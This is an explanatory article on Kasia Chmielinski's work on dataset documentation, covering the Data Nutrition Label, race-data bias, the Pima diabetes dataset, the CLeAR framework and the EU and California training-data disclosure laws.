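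Other details make the effect more plausible. Ten of the 11 read at least part of the datasheet, and four first raised a problem while reading it. The engineer who ignored it was the only one of the 23 who never mentioned an ethical issue, even when asked directly. But Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing. One participant took the datasheet's existence as a sign that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". They still read it critically, but a less careful reader might have stopped there, and the datasheet would then have served as ethics-washing.

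The engineers disagreed much more about what to do. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the US population, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people. The Label might help more than a datasheet here, because its alerts come with suggested remedies.

More recent studies mostly examine the documentation rather than its readers. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked 100 popular datasets on four websites, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, against a list of information that users should always have. Advice on how to use the data appeared most often, while explanations of how the data came about and who would maintain it were very often missing. Publishers would help fill those gaps by answering the Label's questions about collection and management,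 although the redesign had concentrated on intended use, where existing documentation was already strongest.

Research on privacy labels, which Holland and colleagues cited as a precedent, is also a limited guide to designing dataset labels. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), a study of people working with privacy-protected Wikipedia data, pointed out that privacy labels explain a company's safeguards to the people whose data it collects. Someone about to analyse a dataset needs to know what it is good for.

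Even thorough documentation can hide a weak part of a dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) praised the documentation of XTREMESPEECH, a collection that covers four countries and four languages, but the Kenyan part had a kappa of only 0.13. Kappa measures how far two sets of judgements agree beyond chance, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the items, a kappa of 0.13 means agreement on only 56.5 per cent. A single quality badge for the whole collection would hide this low agreement, while an alert could report it only if somebody had checked the Kenyan part separately.

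## Fellowships, United Nations work and the public case for AI transparency (2022 to 2026)

By spring 2022 Chmielinski had left McKinsey and held four posts besides the Data Nutrition Project, two of them at Harvard. Over the next few years, Chmielinski increasingly argued that law and custom should require other people to document their datasets too.

### Harvard, the Partnership on AI and the United Nations

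The Shorenstein Center (2022), Harvard's research centre on media and politics, named Chmielinski one of three new fellows that spring. The account below draws on the Center's biography of Chmielinski and later ones, which give exact start or end dates for few of the posts.

| Post | Known dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate, Berkman Klein Center | Spring 2022 or earlier, to at least August 2025 | Standards for datasets |
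| Fellow, Shorenstein Center | Spring 2022 | Policies and tools for responsible algorithms |
| Senior researcher, Partnership on AI | In post in spring 2022 | Documentation of machine learning |
| Senior adviser, UN Centre for Humanitarian Data | In post in spring 2022, left by November 2023 | Data quality |
| Resident, Bellagio Center | 2023 | Not stated |
| Practitioner fellow, Stanford | 2023–24 | Labels for data on race and ethnicity |

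The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. It leads ABOUT ML, a long-running effort to develop and test ways of documenting AI systems. Chmielinski probably worked on it, given their field, but their biographies don't mention it.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data belongs to OCHA, the UN office that coordinates emergency relief. It runs an online exchange where aid organisations share figures on crises, such as how many people have fled a town. In their TED talk, Chmielinski said the Data Nutrition Project had worked with experts at the United Nations to build the Label into their work. There appears to be no public account of the results.

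In November 2022 a Harvard law clinic sent the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, a comment on commercial surveillance on behalf of the Berkman Klein Center and its associates. The center lists the comment on Chmielinski's page, which suggests that Chmielinski contributed. The Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted Chmielinski's residency at its Bellagio retreat on Lake Como, mentions their artistic projects about technology and democracy but not what they worked on there.

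### Race data at Stanford

For the Stanford fellowship, Chmielinski proposed to build Dataset Nutrition Labels for commonly used datasets on race and ethnicity, according to Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity. They wanted to start with data on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, the community they belong to and know best, and to end with guidelines for anyone deciding whether to collect such data.

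Nobody can test a model for racial bias without data on people's races, but that data is sensitive because someone could steal it or the company could use it to discriminate.

One way round this is to let a program guess each person's race from their name and address, as the programs that misjudged Chmielinski did. This avoids asking anyone, but it makes bias look smaller than it is. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them Asian American. Its model misjudges 20 per cent of the Asian American patients and 5 per cent of the others. A program guesses that 1,000 patients are Asian American and is right about 700 of them. If the model's error rate for each actual group is the same whether or not the program guessed the patients' race correctly, the hospital would see these results.

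| Group | Patients | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American, as patients identify themselves | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Everyone else, as patients identify themselves | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Asian American, as the program guesses | 1,000 | 155 | 15.5% |
| Everyone else, as the program guesses | 9,000 | 495 | 5.5% |

The true error rate is four times as high for Asian American patients, but the hospital would think it was less than three times as high. A smaller gap could be indistinguishable from statistical noise.

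Asking people directly gives better data but raises the question of how much detail to ask for. "Asian American" covers people with origins in dozens of countries, and a model might work well for one group and badly for another. More detailed categories have fewer people in each, so if a town has only one Hmong family, a row of data that gives both town and ethnicity identifies that family.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, offers one compromise by letting developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. Developers must also protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Chmielinski's guidelines might have helped people apply such a rule, but they appear to be unpublished. Chmielinski told Stanford PACS in November 2023 that the debate about ChatGPT and the EU's plans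 had drawn them away from the research.

### Zombie datasets

In the same interview, Chmielinski asked readers to send in "zombie datasets", harmful datasets that people keep reusing. They were collecting stories about these datasets for a podcast. Their main example was the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, which they said "will never die, even though it should".

The table comes from a US government study of diabetes among the Pima, a Native American people in Arizona. Each of its 768 rows describes a woman aged 21 or over, with details such as her age, blood sugar and number of pregnancies, and whether she developed diabetes within five years. The table is small and free, with a clear question to answer, so teachers have used it for decades to introduce students to machine learning.

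Chmielinski complained that people use the Pima diabetes dataset without understanding that the numbers "represent women's bodies". Chmielinski also said the definition of diabetes came from the original study. The blood-sugar threshold that doctors adopted did draw on research among the Pima, but that research covered much more than the dataset's 768 rows.

There are also practical reasons for caution. A program trained on the Pima table would overestimate the risk of diabetes in populations where the disease is less common, and would frighten many people unnecessarily. The Pima had one of the highest rates of diabetes ever measured, and 268 of the women in the table, or 35 per cent, developed it. Suppose a test result is three times as common among women who go on to develop diabetes as among those who don't. In the table, that result would raise the odds of diabetes from 0.54 (268 to 500)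 to about 1.6, a probability of 62 per cent. In a population where only 10 per cent develop diabetes, the same result would raise the odds from 0.11 to 0.33, a probability of 25 per cent.

The table also contains errors that a good label would disclose. It records a blood pressure of zero for 35 women and an insulin level of zero for nearly half of all the women, because whoever prepared the file entered missing measurements as zeros.

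But a label might not be enough. Kaggle, a popular data science website, already states on the download page that all the patients are Pima women aged at least 21. If users overlook that sentence, they may overlook a label too. The Label's alerts might work better because they explain to developers what a fact means for a particular use, but this example is evidence against the view that the main problem is missing information.

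### The CLeAR framework

By 2024 there were at least a dozen schemes for documenting datasets, models and whole AI systems. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) set out four principles for choosing or designing such a scheme: documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust.

The 13 authors included people behind several rival schemes. Michael Hind of IBM had worked on FactSheets, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face on model cards and Angelina McMillan-Major on data statements. Chmielinski shared first authorship with Sarah Newman and Chris Kranzinger, both of the Data Nutrition Project. The Daily Tribune's copy of TIME's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI includes Mitchell but not Chmielinski.

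The paper also admits that each principle has a cost. The examples in the table are the paper's own.

| Principle | Meaning | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Documents share a format, so readers can set one beside another | Standard questions miss what is special about a dataset | FactSheets lets owners write their own questions, which suits each system better but makes comparison harder |
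| Legible | The intended readers can understand it | A simple account leaves out technical detail | Meta's System Cards explain the Instagram feed to the public but omit how engineers trained the models |
| Actionable | Readers can use it to make a decision | Useful detail may expose people or trade secrets | The Sovereign Bodies Institute publishes only a data dictionary for its database of missing and murdered Indigenous people |
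| Robust | Someone keeps it up to date | Upkeep takes time and money | Hugging Face found that the most useful parts of a model card, such as those on bias and risks, were the hardest to write |

Even comparable documents need different contents in different fields. The paper contrasts software that looks for cancer in scans with a spam filter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show cancer. A program that calls every scan healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but finds no cancers. Its documentation should therefore give its sensitivity, the share of real cancers it finds. For a spam filter, where losing a real email can be as bad as letting spam through, overall accuracy may be the better figure.

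The principles include no rule for resolving conflicts between them. A company could leave out almost anything and claim it did so for legibility or privacy. Under the paper's proposals, developers could also redact trade secrets, and many AI companies consider the contents of their training data to be trade secrets. Chmielinski and colleagues left regulators to decide what companies could withhold.

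They were firmer about requiring documentation, arguing that nobody should be allowed to create, use or sell a dataset, model or AI system without it. They also argued that developers should write it as they build, because people forget details if they wait until the end. They conceded that documentation can't hold anyone to account unless someone reads it and has the power to act.

In a later webinar for the Open Source Initiative, *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, Chmielinski applied the framework's principles to three real documents. A dataset's page on Hugging Face had a standard format and stayed attached to the data, but it had no revision date and little advice on use. Google's model card for Gemini had dates and contact details, but it was a PDF, which is awkward to update or compare with others. Chmielinski gave their own Label credit for clear advice on use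 but marked it down because it is not attached to the dataset, so anyone who downloads the data from elsewhere may never see it.

Developers still document AI models in ways that are hard to compare. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang examined the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They counted 947 different section names, about nine for every model, and found information on usage under 97 different headings. Even when the information is the same, inconsistent headings make it hard for a person or a program to find. Researchers cite the framework in *TechOps* (2025), a set of templates for meeting the EU's documentation rules, but that doesn't show that companies have adopted it.

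### The TED talk

The transcript of the TED talk is undated, but Chmielinski said in the talk that the EU's AI Act had "just passed this week". They must have meant the final approval by the EU's governments on 21 May 2024, rather than the European Parliament's vote that March, because they also discussed DBRX, a language model that came out two weeks after the vote. Harvard published the CLeAR paper on the same day as the final approval.

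In the talk, Chmielinski compared AI to a café that sells delicious sandwiches, some of which make people ill, and refuses to list the ingredients. According to VoiceTube's transcript, Chmielinski then gave two reasons why anybody would label a dataset. The first is that the law requires it, as with nutrition labels on food. The second is custom. Restaurants, for example, began marking gluten-free dishes without being legally required to, as more people learned how serious an intolerance can be.

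Chmielinski saw signs of a similar custom in AI, with some people labelling their datasets and others asking for labels. But Chmielinski also thought the problem was growing faster than the remedy. GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from 300 billion words or parts of words. Chmielinski put the figure for DBRX at eight trillion, while its developer, Databricks, gave 12 trillion, which would be a fortyfold increase in under four years. Companies had also become more secretive about what their training data contained.

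Chmielinski ended with three demands on companies:

1. They should tell people what data they are gathering. People could then ask whether it is private or under copyright, and object.
2. They should explain what they will do with the data before they do it. A company would need a plan, and would probably gather less.
3. They should describe the data they used to train an AI system. Labels are meant for this, especially when the company won't release the data itself.

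The second demand is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. A bank that collects repayment records can say it wants to predict defaults, but a company that copies much of the public internet can truthfully say it wants to train a general-purpose model, which tells the people who wrote those pages very little. Chmielinski's example of a good training set, data on adults in one region for a diabetes model used there, assumes a single purpose known in advance.

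### Disclosure rules since 2024

Two laws now partly meet the third demand. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template calls for the names of large public datasets and a list of the top 10 per cent of internet domains the companies took material from, ranked by amount. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

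California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires generative AI developers to post a summary of their training data, including where it came from, when they collected it and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. They must also explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, which is similar to a question on the Label.

Both laws mainly require developers to disclose what data they used. Neither requires them to say which groups the data leaves out or which uses would be unsafe, the information that Chmielinski's redesigned Label puts first. The summaries will therefore be more useful to a newspaper that suspects a company of copying its articles than to a hospital choosing a diagnostic model.

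The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closer to the Label's concerns. They cover uses such as credit scoring, where Chmielinski first built models, and require developers to check their data for bias and gaps. Developers must also keep a technical file, which can include datasheets on the training data, but the file is for the authorities, not the public. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

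Some of the momentum that Chmielinski described has been lost in the United States and Canada. The CLeAR paper listed President Biden's executive order on AI and a Canadian bill among the signs that documentation rules were coming. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order, and the bill lapsed when Canada's parliamentary session ended.

### Extinction and present discrimination

Chmielinski thought lawmakers were spending their limited time on the wrong danger. In the November 2023 interview, Chmielinski contrasted talk of "the Terminator coming in and killing us" with "the real problems that we're all confronting right now". They said that AI systems were already discriminating and that policymakers were still not talking about data. Earlier that year, hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics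 and nuclear war.

Chmielinski's complaint was about priorities, and they did not argue that such a catastrophe was impossible or unlikely. The complaint depends on the two concerns competing. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the statement, responded to similar criticism by saying that societies can manage several risks at once and that ignoring either kind would be reckless. Some remedies also address both concerns. For example, an inspector who can see a model's training data could check whether it leaves out groups of patients and whether it contains instructions for making weapons.

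In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about an AI catastrophe makes people worry less about AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

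This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about parliaments, which cannot spend the same hour on two bills, and reading headlines in a survey is much less exposure than months of news coverage. But Chmielinski's own experience does not fit the complaint very well either. They said ChatGPT and European regulation had distracted them from research on race data, and the regulation has since produced some of the disclosure they wanted.

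### Current roles

By August 2025 Chmielinski was Senior Advisor on Data and AI at the United Nations and executive director of the Data Nutrition Project, and remained an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center. The UN job seems to be different from the post at OCHA, which earlier biographies describe as a past role.

Their recent work has covered similar subjects. The center's page links them to a November 2024 paper on the future of the data economy and to a March 2025 article in the *Harvard Political Review* about biased data in medical AI. They spoke at New York University's main library in August 2025. There appears to be no public record yet of new work from 2026.
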